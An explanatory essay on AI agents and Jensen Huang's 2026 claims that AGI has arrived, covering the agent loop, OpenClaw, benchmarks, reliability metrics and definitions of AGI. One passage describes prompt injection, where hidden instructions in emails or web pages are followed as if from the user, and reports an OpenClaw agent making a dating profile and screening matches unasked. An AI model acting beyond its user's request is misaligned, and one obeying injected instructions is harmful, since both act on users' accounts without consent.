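# Do current AI agents already amount to artificial general intelligence? Jensen Huang's claim and the evidence that would test it

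## What is an AI agent, and how is its ability tested?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI whose abilities match people's across a broad range of tasks. In 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that the field had achieved it and pointed to AI agents as evidence. Judging that claim requires knowing what agents are and how researchers test them.

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, it can only reply. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard meaning for the word "agent". OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while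 Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Some people use the word for a chatbot that calls a single tool, others only for a system that pursues an objective over many steps. A claim about what "agents" can do therefore depends a good deal on which kind of system the speaker means.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Most other agents work in much the same way. An ordinary program, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The model only produces text and can't operate the computer directly, so the harness runs the tool, adds the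 result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an agent to build a one-page website and publish it. The model first outputs a command to list the files in the owner's folder. The harness runs the command and returns a list containing a photograph and a note of the opening hours. The model outputs a command to read the note. With the hours now in the prompt, it writes the code for the page and a command to save it. It then calls a browser tool, which returns a screenshot with a gap where the photograph should be, because the code misspells the file name. The model outputs a correction, and after a second screenshot looks right, it outputs a command to upload the page. The hosting service returns an error because the agent isn't logged in. If the owner has stored a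 password where the agent can use it, the loop continues and the page goes live. Otherwise, the model asks the owner about the login and the loop ends.

Nobody had to plan this sequence in advance, because each step depended on the result of the one before. An agent working this way can recover from an error that would stop a fixed script, but an early mistake, such as a misread Sunday closing time, can also carry through every later step and end up on the published page.

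The tools determine what an agent can affect. Codex has tools for running commands on the user's machine, searching the web and keeping a plan up to date, and users can connect more from outside services. The harness also limits what the agent can do. Codex's prompt specifies which folders the model may write to and when it should ask the user for permission, and the command tool runs in a sandbox (a restricted area of the computer). Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside services, which have to enforce their own restrictions.

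Memory is a harder problem, because every pass through the loop makes the prompt longer. A model can handle only so much text in one call, a limit known as its context window, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may fill it. Codex deals with this by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. Between jobs, agents usually store memory in files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how this works in OpenClaw, an agent program discussed below. Files of instructions are automatically added to the prompt on every turn, and they direct the agent to read its saved memories and daily logs before doing anything else. The agent can therefore use on Friday a preference it wrote down on Monday. The underlying model has not changed, so if someone deletes the file, the preference is lost.

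An agent can also start other agents, much as it would call any other tool. It divides up the job, gives each part to a separate copy with its own prompt and context window, and combines the results. In the bakery example, one copy might write the page while another checks it against the note of opening hours. The copies can work in parallel and get through more material than one context window holds, but a person or an agent then has to catch the errors that arise from combining their work.

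### OpenClaw

Programmers were already familiar with agents of this kind in 2025, but OpenClaw brought them to a much wider public. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. Trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, led him to rename it Moltbot that month and OpenClaw three days later. It is free and open-source. Users install it on their own machines and message it through apps they already have, such as WhatsApp or Discord (Binns, 2026). OpenClaw has no language model of its own and sends its prompts to whichever model the user connects, so an impressive result from OpenClaw is largely a result from Claude, GPT or some other model.

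OpenClaw uses the same loop in a new setting. It can work with a person's real email, calendar and accounts, and a timer starts a new turn about every half hour even if nobody has written to it. *The Lobster in the Machine*, an essay from the United Nations University, presents this as the moment when AI went from answering questions to running people's lives, which overstates what most users got but conveys the mood of early 2026. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Moltbook, a social network intended for agents, had also become a news story. In mid-February the programmer Willison (2026) remarked on a vague Super Bowl commercial for a company that promised an easy version of OpenClaw but only let visitors to its site reserve a name.

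That same month Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI and that OpenClaw would pass to a foundation. The OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit with full-time staff, now runs the project. Dave Morin chairs it, according to AI Engineer, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation lists OpenAI among the major donors and Nvidia among the partners. Nvidia offers a package that installs OpenClaw together with its own models. Development has been quick. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) counts 933 contributors to the version released on 30 August.

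The access that makes OpenClaw useful also makes it risky. An email or web page may contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if the user had written them, an attack known as prompt injection. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks, citing security. Even without an attack, an agent may do things its user didn't ask for. Jack Luo, a computer science student, let an OpenClaw agent explore sites built for agents and later found that it had made a dating profile and was screening matches.

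### Benchmarks, human baselines and what a score means

Anecdotes like these show that agents do things, but they are a poor guide to how often agents succeed. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare different systems on the same tasks. OSWorld is a good example because it tests computer use, which nearly every office job involves. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the agent receives an instruction and has to carry it out on a computer running Linux. The 361 tasks involve ordinary programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an email client, and a small piece of code checks whether each task is done.

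A score of 60% means little without something to compare it with. A human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions, provides that comparison. When OSWorld first appeared, human participants completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best agent completed 12.24%, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. By August 2026, agents had passed that human score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top entry at 90.2%. The comparison is a little rough because the maintainers repaired faulty tasks and scoring code in July 2025, after the human participants had taken the test, and people might do better on the repaired version. Even so, the repairs are far too small an explanation for agents' rise from 12% to around 90%.

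At that level a benchmark is close to saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to separate them. Some of the remaining failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed in that popular coding benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. Agent benchmarks now become outdated quickly, so a low score from a year ago is weak evidence about what agents cannot do today.

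High scores can also be misread. According to Epoch AI, an agent that scores 90% on OSWorld can carry out simple, realistic tasks in a Linux environment. That ability is real, but it is narrower than being able to use a computer as an office worker does, which is how people tend to read the result. The difference is a matter of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. The successor benchmark narrows the gap by using longer tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. It reports both the share of tasks an agent completes and a partial score for the checkpoints it passes. The partial score will look better, but an employer still needs someone to finish any work the agent leaves incomplete.

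Many benchmarks have weak construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A test can also mislead without containing any errors. In one of the paper's examples, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles awkward numbers. The review stops at 2024, so it misses most current tests for agents, but the same questions apply to them.

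### Once, reliably, and without help

"The agent can build a website" may mean that it has done so once, that it does so nearly every time, or that it does so without human intervention. People often confuse these claims, which require different evidence.

A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how reliably. To measure both, researchers run the same task several times and report two figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time therefore has a pass@5 of more than 99.9% and a pass^5 of about 33%. Pass@k is the relevant figure if someone can review the attempts and pick a good one, while pass^k is relevant if every attempt goes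 straight to a customer.

An average score can hide this difference. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, while another has an 80% chance of success on every task. Both average 80%, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, whereas the second might fail at any of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a consistency score. It takes the success rate p for each task over repeated runs, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent's overall score is 1 and the second's is 0.36.

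Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each one five times on every task in two benchmarks. One covers general assistant work such as web research, and the other simulates customer service, with refunds and changes to bookings. Consistency remained low, as agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. However, recent models broke fewer rules and gave better estimates of their chances of success. The researchers combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one measure, which improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose much faster.

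This is good evidence that reliability does not come automatically with ability, but the customer-service benchmark had only 26 usable tasks, each benchmark used a single harness, and the study does not include Claude Fable 5 or any later model. The distinction between ability and reliability also fades when success rates are very high. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task gets a consistency score of 0.96 whether or not anyone designed it to be consistent. Reliability matters most on work that agents can do but have not mastered, and most of the argument about AGI concerns that kind of work.

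The severity of failures matters as well as their frequency. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, points out that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A simple count of failures would treat misspelling a heading the same as deleting a company's database.

Autonomy is how much of a task the agent does without human direction, correction or rescue. In the bakery example, the owner chose the job and may have had to supply a password. Another owner might have noticed the wrong closing time halfway through, or run the agent five times and kept the best page. Accounts of what an agent "did" often leave out this kind of help. Benchmarks also include some help, because their designers pick the task, state it clearly and prepare the computer. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the need for reliability grows with autonomy. Programmers widely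 adopted coding assistants despite their errors because a person reviews the work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working alone.

These measurements don't define AGI. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, and they still differ over how broad a system's abilities must be and which people to compare it with. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought it into wider use in the 2000s to distinguish general AI from programs built for a single task.

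## What has Jensen Huang claimed, and does his argument hold?

Huang said three times in 2026 that AGI had been achieved: on a podcast in March, on a call with investors in August and in a post on X in September. He was Nvidia's chief executive each time. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November, and the reasons were unrelated to AGI. The three statements differ in strength, and March was the only time he argued the point at any length.

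### The podcast in March

Lex Fridman published his podcast interview with Huang on 23 March. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman offered a definition of AGI that he called perhaps "ridiculous". The system would essentially have to do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. It would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them, manage, and build a team of agents and people. Fridman asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

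Fridman then asked whether an AI system could run a company. Huang said it was possible, because "you said a billion, and you didn't say forever." An agent, he said, might create "some interesting little app" that a few billion people used for 50 cents before it went out of business. Huang said the internet era had produced plenty of companies like that, and most of their websites were no more sophisticated than what an agent could generate today. He added that he couldn't have predicted any of those companies.

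When Fridman remarked that people would now expect to launch an agent and make a lot of money, Huang said this was already happening, and that people in China were getting their agents to look for jobs, do work and make money. He said he wouldn't be surprised if an agent produced a digital influencer, or an app for feeding a virtual pet, that became an instant success and faded after a couple of months. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

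Huang almost certainly said "Claw" and "OpenClaw", but the official transcript has "Claude" and "Open-Claude", which would make this a claim about Anthropic's model. The transcript may contain errors, according to the podcast's website, and in another passage it has "Grok", the name of a chatbot, where Huang seems to mean Groq, a chip company that works with Nvidia. Another transcription of the AGI passage has "OpenClaw", and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* interprets the name the same way. OpenClaw isn't tied to any one model, so Huang was describing what agents in general could do rather than praising one laboratory's product.

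Press accounts have also misattributed the $1 billion definition. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, credits it to Huang, but it was Fridman's. In 2023, Huang described AGI as software that could pass tests of human intelligence about as well as people do, and he expected it within five years, by 2028. Exam results would be direct evidence under that definition but irrelevant under Fridman's. A person could reasonably think that AI had met one of these standards and not the other, so Huang's "now" in March doesn't simply mean that his earlier forecast came true early.

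### The earnings call and the post on X

Huang made a weaker claim on 26 August, concluding that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI." According to the transcript of NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he was answering Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, who had asked what would happen to demand if AI began to improve itself and AGI arrived. Huang said that demand would rise further, and that Nvidia, which had roughly 40,000 employees, would in future also have 400,000 or even 4 million agents running continuously. He added that agents already improve themselves in a loose way, because after each run an agent can update the file of instructions it will use next time.

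He then played the idea down, calling such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He said the important things for the industry were that AI was doing useful work, that it was generating "profitable tokens", and that more computing power would generate more of them. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token.

Eleven days later he dropped the qualification. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on Friday 4 September, and that Sunday Huang replied to the announcement on X. Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) gives the full wording. Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and had gone from ChatGPT to Astra in four years. He then wrote "AGI has arrived," congratulated the OpenAI team and said that another 400,000 GPUs,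 the type of chip used for AI, would come online next. According to Roytburg, Huang had deleted an earlier version that put the number of training chips at 300,000.

The post doesn't define AGI or give evidence of what Astra can do. The number of chips measures what went into the model, and four years is a measure of speed. Huang left readers to supply the argument, though he could have cited better evidence from the results that OpenAI published. Times of Oman lists these results, which include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the test of longer computer tasks, and near-perfect scores on benchmarks of mathematics and reasoning. They deserve a separate examination.

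OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the model by announcing the start of an "AGI era", according to TechSpot. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post. The two reactions are compatible, since someone who believed that AGI had arrived might want to slow down for that reason.

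Reporters disagree on how often Huang has made the claim. Roytburg counts two declarations before September, while TechSpot treats the September post as the second of the year, probably because they differ on whether "for many tasks" counts as declaring AGI. Huang's first public statement after his resignation, a post on 17 November, did not include another declaration. In it he apologised for his conduct and offered to return as chief executive, according to *Jensen Huang says he’s willing to return to Nvidia* (Deutscher, 2026).

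### The argument in steps

The March interview is the place to look for an argument that AGI is already here. Put in order, Huang's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A system is AGI if it can start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion.
2. The company does not have to last.
3. An app that a few billion people pay 50 cents to use, and that closes soon afterwards, would be such a company.
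4. Most of the websites behind the short-lived companies of the internet era were no more sophisticated than what an OpenClaw agent can build today.
5. An OpenClaw agent could therefore create such an app.
6. AGI is therefore already here.

Huang was speaking off the cuff and didn't lay out his argument this neatly. He might well reject one of the steps if he saw the list, but he needs something like all six to get from Fridman's question to his answer.

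The comparison with early websites is the strongest part of Huang's argument. Many of those sites were simple by today's standards, and an agent can now write and publish a simple web service. But the code was seldom what made the companies behind them succeed. Thousands of other people could have built similar sites, and many did without attracting many visitors. Being able to build such a site therefore doesn't show that an agent could build a successful company.

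### What the 50-cent app would be worth

Two billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, paying 50 cents each would bring in $1 billion. Huang said "a few billion", so his imaginary app would bring in more than the $1 billion in Fridman's definition. However, that money is one-time revenue, and Fridman had asked about a company *worth* more than $1 billion.

Investors value a company by adding up the profits they expect it to make, after dividing each by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly return they require and t is the number of years until the profit arrives. If payment fees, computing, advertising and tax took 40% of the app's revenue, two billion customers would bring in a profit of $600 million. An investor who knew the app was about to fade would pay no more than that for the whole company, and after it closed, only its cash would be left to buy. A profit of $1 billion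 would require about 3.3 billion paying customers.

A company that lasts can reach the same value with far fewer customers. If investors require a return of 10% a year, a steady profit of $100 million a year is worth $100 million ÷ 0.10, or $1 billion. At the same prices and costs, earning that profit takes about 330 million customers who each pay 50 cents a year, a tenth as many as in Huang's example. But the company has to keep those customers by fixing what they complain about and responding when a competitor copies the product, and it has to replace the ones who leave. This work is most of running a company, and Huang's example leaves it out by allowing the company to go out of business.

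The example can be read more generously. If people paid 50 cents a month, a billion customers would bring in $1 billion in two months. Or investors might not realise that the app was a fad, and at its peak they might value the company at several billion dollars, as they did with some companies during the internet boom. The company would then meet the letter of Fridman's definition for a few weeks. But that valuation would rest on a mistaken belief that the company would last. It would be evidence that an agent had made something popular, which is impressive enough, but not that the agent could run a business.

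### From one hit to running a company

Huang was right that Fridman hadn't said "forever". But Fridman had said "start, grow, and run", and had listed the work involved. In Huang's story, an agent creates an app that suddenly becomes popular, but nobody sells anything, manages anyone or deals with a problem.

Someone running an app with two billion paying users would have to open a bank account, accept payments in dozens of currencies, pay taxes, answer regulators and keep the service online as demand grew rapidly. Fridman's definition allows for people on the team, so an agent could hire help and still qualify, provided the agent managed them. If the app's owner did all this instead, the example would show a person using a helpful programming tool to run a company.

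Fridman's definition is a reasonable rough test of general ability, although one can object that running a company is only one occupation. Running a technology company is unusually broad work that involves engineering, sales, hiring, law, negotiation and planning over several years, and building a billion-dollar one normally requires most of those skills. A system that could build and run one from beginning to end, more than once, could probably do many other jobs too.

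Huang's viral app example relies on a loophole in the definition. A system could pass by writing one small program that happens to catch on, which would demonstrate programming ability and luck. This is the problem of construct validity again, because passing would no longer indicate the other skills that made the test interesting.

He also gave a good reason for caution about two minutes after claiming AGI. Discussing people's worries about their jobs, he told Fridman that the purpose of a job and the tasks involved in it are "related, not the same". He gave the example of radiologists, who researchers had predicted would disappear once computers could read scans better than people. By Huang's account, computers reached that level around 2020 and the number of radiologists grew anyway, because their purpose is to diagnose disease and reading scans is only part of that. Whether or not he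 has the history of radiology right, the distinction also applies to chief executives. An agent that writes an app has done one task involved in starting a technology company, which by Huang's own reasoning is different from doing the job.

Huang ended by saying that 100,000 agents had no chance of building Nvidia. This narrows his claim to small, simple ventures that might take off, without retracting it. Fridman had begun by asking for a system that could do Huang's job, but he set the bar at $1 billion, a tiny fraction of Nvidia's value. Almost no human could build Nvidia either, so a system could match most people at most things and still have no chance of building it.

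### From possible to achieved

Fridman asked when a system would be *able* to build such a company, so Huang didn't strictly need to point to one that existed. A strong swimmer may be able to cross the English Channel without ever having tried, and her times over shorter distances would be evidence that she could.

But Huang didn't say that agents had this kind of ability, only that success was "possible" and "not out of the question", which means that nobody can rule it out. Someone who buys a lottery ticket might win, but nobody would describe them as able to win lotteries. To justify saying "achieved", Huang would need evidence that an agent trying to succeed would have a reasonable chance.

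When many agents launch apps, it is easy to mistake one agent's luck for skill. Suppose that each app has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a gigantic hit, and that the chances are independent. If 100,000 agents launch one app each, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%. With three million agents, it rises to about 95%. This is the pass@k measure with a very large k. The successful agent would make headlines, though it would be no better at business than the others. Huang admitted that he couldn't have predicted the hits of the internet era, which suggests that luck played a large part in those too.

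Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company. But until somebody sees one built by a single person with an AI model, or by an agent alone, he said, "it's a hypothetical". Huang's example is also hypothetical. A real case would not settle everything, since it might have succeeded by luck where many others failed, but people could examine how much the owner did, how many other agents had failed, and whether the same agent could do it again.

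The only thing Huang described as actually happening was that people in China were getting agents "to try to go out and look for jobs". How many of these agents found work, and how much they earned after costs, can be checked, but Huang gave no figures. Even an agent that earned a steady wage would be a long way from a company worth $1 billion.

So the March argument fails, mainly because Huang treats a hit product as if it were a company, and the possibility of success as if it were the ability to succeed. His conclusion could still be true, since agents might qualify as AGI for reasons he never mentioned or under a definition that doesn't involve companies.

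### Usefulness and the label

Huang's position in August is easier to defend. AGI became an important milestone because people expected it to mean that machines could do much of the work that people do. If agents already do work that customers will pay for, businesses and workers face real decisions now, whatever anyone calls the technology. A law firm considering an agent for checking contracts needs to know how often it misses a clause and what it costs, not whether it is AGI. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*, an opinion piece published the week after the call, agrees that how people use today's imperfect AI matters far more than whether it qualifies as intelligent.

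On this reading, "we've already achieved AGI" means roughly that people should stop waiting for a special moment because AI has already started to be useful. Many of Huang's critics could accept that. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding". He had recently asked GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model older than Astra, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Huang could count this as useful work and Halperin as evidence against AGI without disagreeing about what happened.

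But this reading makes the statement defensible only by changing its meaning. Spreadsheets have done productive and profitable work for decades without anyone considering them generally intelligent. The qualifier "for many tasks" has a similar weakness, because the "general" in AGI implies breadth. A system may match people on thousands of tasks and fail at thousands of others that most people find easy. The self-improvement that Huang described doesn't close this gap by itself, because it only improves the agent's notes.

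Some decisions also depend heavily on how broad AI's abilities are. A government can help displaced office workers retrain for the remaining office tasks if agents can do many but not most of them, but that policy will fail if agents can do nearly all of them. The term AGI is useful for describing the second situation, even if people disagree about where it begins. Huang used the term again without qualification less than two weeks after calling such milestones senseless, though he was congratulating a customer in a post and may not have meant it as a considered judgment.

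### The seller's interest

Roytburg reports that after the September post, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. TechSpot wrote that in both March and September Huang sounded as if he was "just trying to sell more Nvidia chips", and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* made the same complaint. Others thought his position at Nvidia qualified him to judge, including a cryptocurrency executive who called him the "most credible referee".

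Huang's financial incentive was large. On the August call, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, including $89 billion from data centres. Huang told investors that an agent probably needs 15 to 100 times as much computing power as a person using a model directly, so Nvidia gains more from enthusiasm about agents than about chatbots. The company had also invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories. OpenAI, whose model Huang was praising in September, is one of Nvidia's largest customers, with existing and planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of its equipment. At the $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia gives for its current and next generations of hardware, those commitments would be worth very roughly $300 billion to $480 billion.

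Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, acknowledged on the call that some people would call its support for the laboratories "circular financing", since Nvidia helps fund companies that buy its products. She replied that the laboratories have proven technology and fast-growing demand, and that Nvidia could redeploy the equipment to other customers if one of them ran into trouble. Her reply addresses investors' worries about losing money, but it doesn't make Huang a disinterested judge of what the laboratories have built. If anything, it shows how large a stake Nvidia has in their success.

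How much should this count against him? A statement is evidence for a claim to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. In terms of odds:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

In an invented example, an impartial expert might have an 80% chance of declaring AGI if it had arrived and a 10% chance if it hadn't, a ratio of 8. Someone who sells AI chips might have a 90% chance of declaring it if it had arrived and a 60% chance if it hadn't, a ratio of 1.5. A listener who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is here should move to about 67% after hearing the expert declare it, but only to about 27% after hearing the seller do so.

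Huang sells AI hardware, so his statement is only weak evidence that AGI has arrived. It would be evidence against AGI only if sellers were more likely to declare AGI when it hadn't arrived than when it had, and there is no obvious reason to think they are. Huang also knows things that most commentators don't, such as how much computing power his customers want and what they use it for. That makes him a more reliable source on demand for AI than on whether its abilities are general.

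Huang's interest is a reason to discount his claims only where listeners have to take his word for something. Anyone can check whether two billion times 50 cents makes a company worth $1 billion, and his March argument would have the same flaws if a critic of Nvidia had made it. His interest matters most in the September post, where he offered only his word.

Huang has used the same objection against other people. Four days after declaring that AGI had arrived, he told a Goldman Sachs conference that there was so much talk about cybersecurity because the industry was preparing to launch products. Creating a problem, he suggested, is an excellent way to make customers want the solution, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Security companies do profit from fear of AI, just as Nvidia profits from excitement about it. Such interests are a good reason to check a claim before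 believing it, but they don't show that the dangers are imaginary or that Huang is wrong about AGI.

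## What would a system have to do to count as AGI?

In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Kahn (2026) points out that Fridman's test of AGI, building a billion-dollar company, is narrower than most definitions, which refer to a vast range of mental skills that a successful founder might not need. Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term, said that an AGI should at least manage "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". Kahn asks which things and which people, and most serious definitions try to answer those two questions.

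People have to choose a definition of AGI, because there is no correct one to discover. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method for replacing a vague everyday word with an exact concept. Carnap held that such a replacement is neither right nor wrong, only more or less satisfactory. It should be exact, simple, fairly close to the ordinary meaning and useful for forming general laws. In one of his examples, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of "fish", which once included whales and seals, with a narrower one that was more useful to science. A good definition of AGI should likewise keep the breadth that "general" implies, let different judges reach the same verdict, and help people predict something useful about any system that qualifies.

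### Doing most paid work

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. Kahn quotes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares systems with people who do the work for a living, and "highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs constant supervision. For example, an agent that drafts good contracts only when a lawyer corrects it has not outperformed the lawyer.

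This definition matters because a system that met it could replace much of the human workforce, regardless of its exam scores. No company could meet it by training a model on the test questions.

The word "most" is the weak point, because whether a system qualifies depends on how work is counted. In an economy of 100 workers, suppose 60 have physical jobs and 40 work at computers for twice the pay. An agent that outperformed every computer worker and nobody else would cover 40% of the jobs but 57% of the wages (80 ÷ 140). It would count as AGI if "most work" were measured by wages, but not by jobs.

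*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes an "Economic Turing Test" from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call a system "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, once it could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

Economic value also changes as agents improve. If agents made translation nearly free, translation would shrink as a share of paid work, and the remaining paid work would increasingly be work that agents couldn't do. Agents could then take over one job after another without ever outperforming people at most of what remained. Some forecasters avoid this problem by fixing the list of jobs in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a threshold under which AI must be able to automate more than 90%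 of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers have adopted it. A fixed list keeps the target from moving, but it is hard to show that a system could do a job unless someone has tried using it for that job.

### Matching a well-educated adult

A second approach tests the abilities that people use in all kinds of work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The paper leaves out economic value because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. That objection applies most directly to definitions based on profit, such as the one reportedly in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. It applies less to the Charter's definition, which requires a system to do many kinds of work.

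Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and studying which scores rose and fell together. If people who do well at one kind of puzzle also tend to do well at another, the two probably draw on a shared ability. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and derived their ten from the rest.

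Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the AGI score, and a score of 100% means AGI. Each ability is divided into narrower parts with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2% for deduction, 4% for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2% for understanding what other people know or believe, 1% for planning and 1% for adapting to feedback. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got 7% out of 10% for this ability, with half marks for induction, none for adapting to feedback and full marks for the other parts.

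| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieving knowledge accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
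| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point improvement came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. Neither model got any points for storing new memories. The tests for that ability use tasks that are easy for people, such as recalling an address that the tester mentioned earlier in the day or the main conflict in a film from the previous weekend.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, examined where GPT-5 lost points. It scored 70.8% on a set of spatial puzzles, where people averaged 88.9%, and gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts. They expected ordinary engineering to fix nearly all these weaknesses, but thought memory would need a breakthrough. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80%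 chance by the end of 2030.

There appears to be no later official score. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 table for its frontier model. The 57% therefore describes a model that is more than a year old and can't be taken as the score of today's agents.

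Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a judgment call. Someone who thinks reasoning matters more than reaction time could reasonably give reasoning more than 10%. They also explain that 100% represents a person who has mastered everything on the list, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a model by hand with the best material available. This makes it harder for companies to train for the test, but two testers may arrive at different scores.

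Memory is harder to assess in an agent, because an OpenClaw agent could use its saved notes to pass some of the tests that GPT-5 failed. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long prompts and searches of stored documents hide the lack of a memory that grows with experience, and that these methods fail on tasks that take days or weeks. But people also use diaries and address books, and we don't count that against them. A fair test might give the agent an unfamiliar job for a month and check whether it improves as much as a new employee would, counting improvements in its files as well as in the model.

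### Levels and profiles

A single threshold also hides how good a system is at different things. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) grades systems on both how well they perform tasks and how many kinds of task they can do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, performed extremely well at one task. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and judging its own work.

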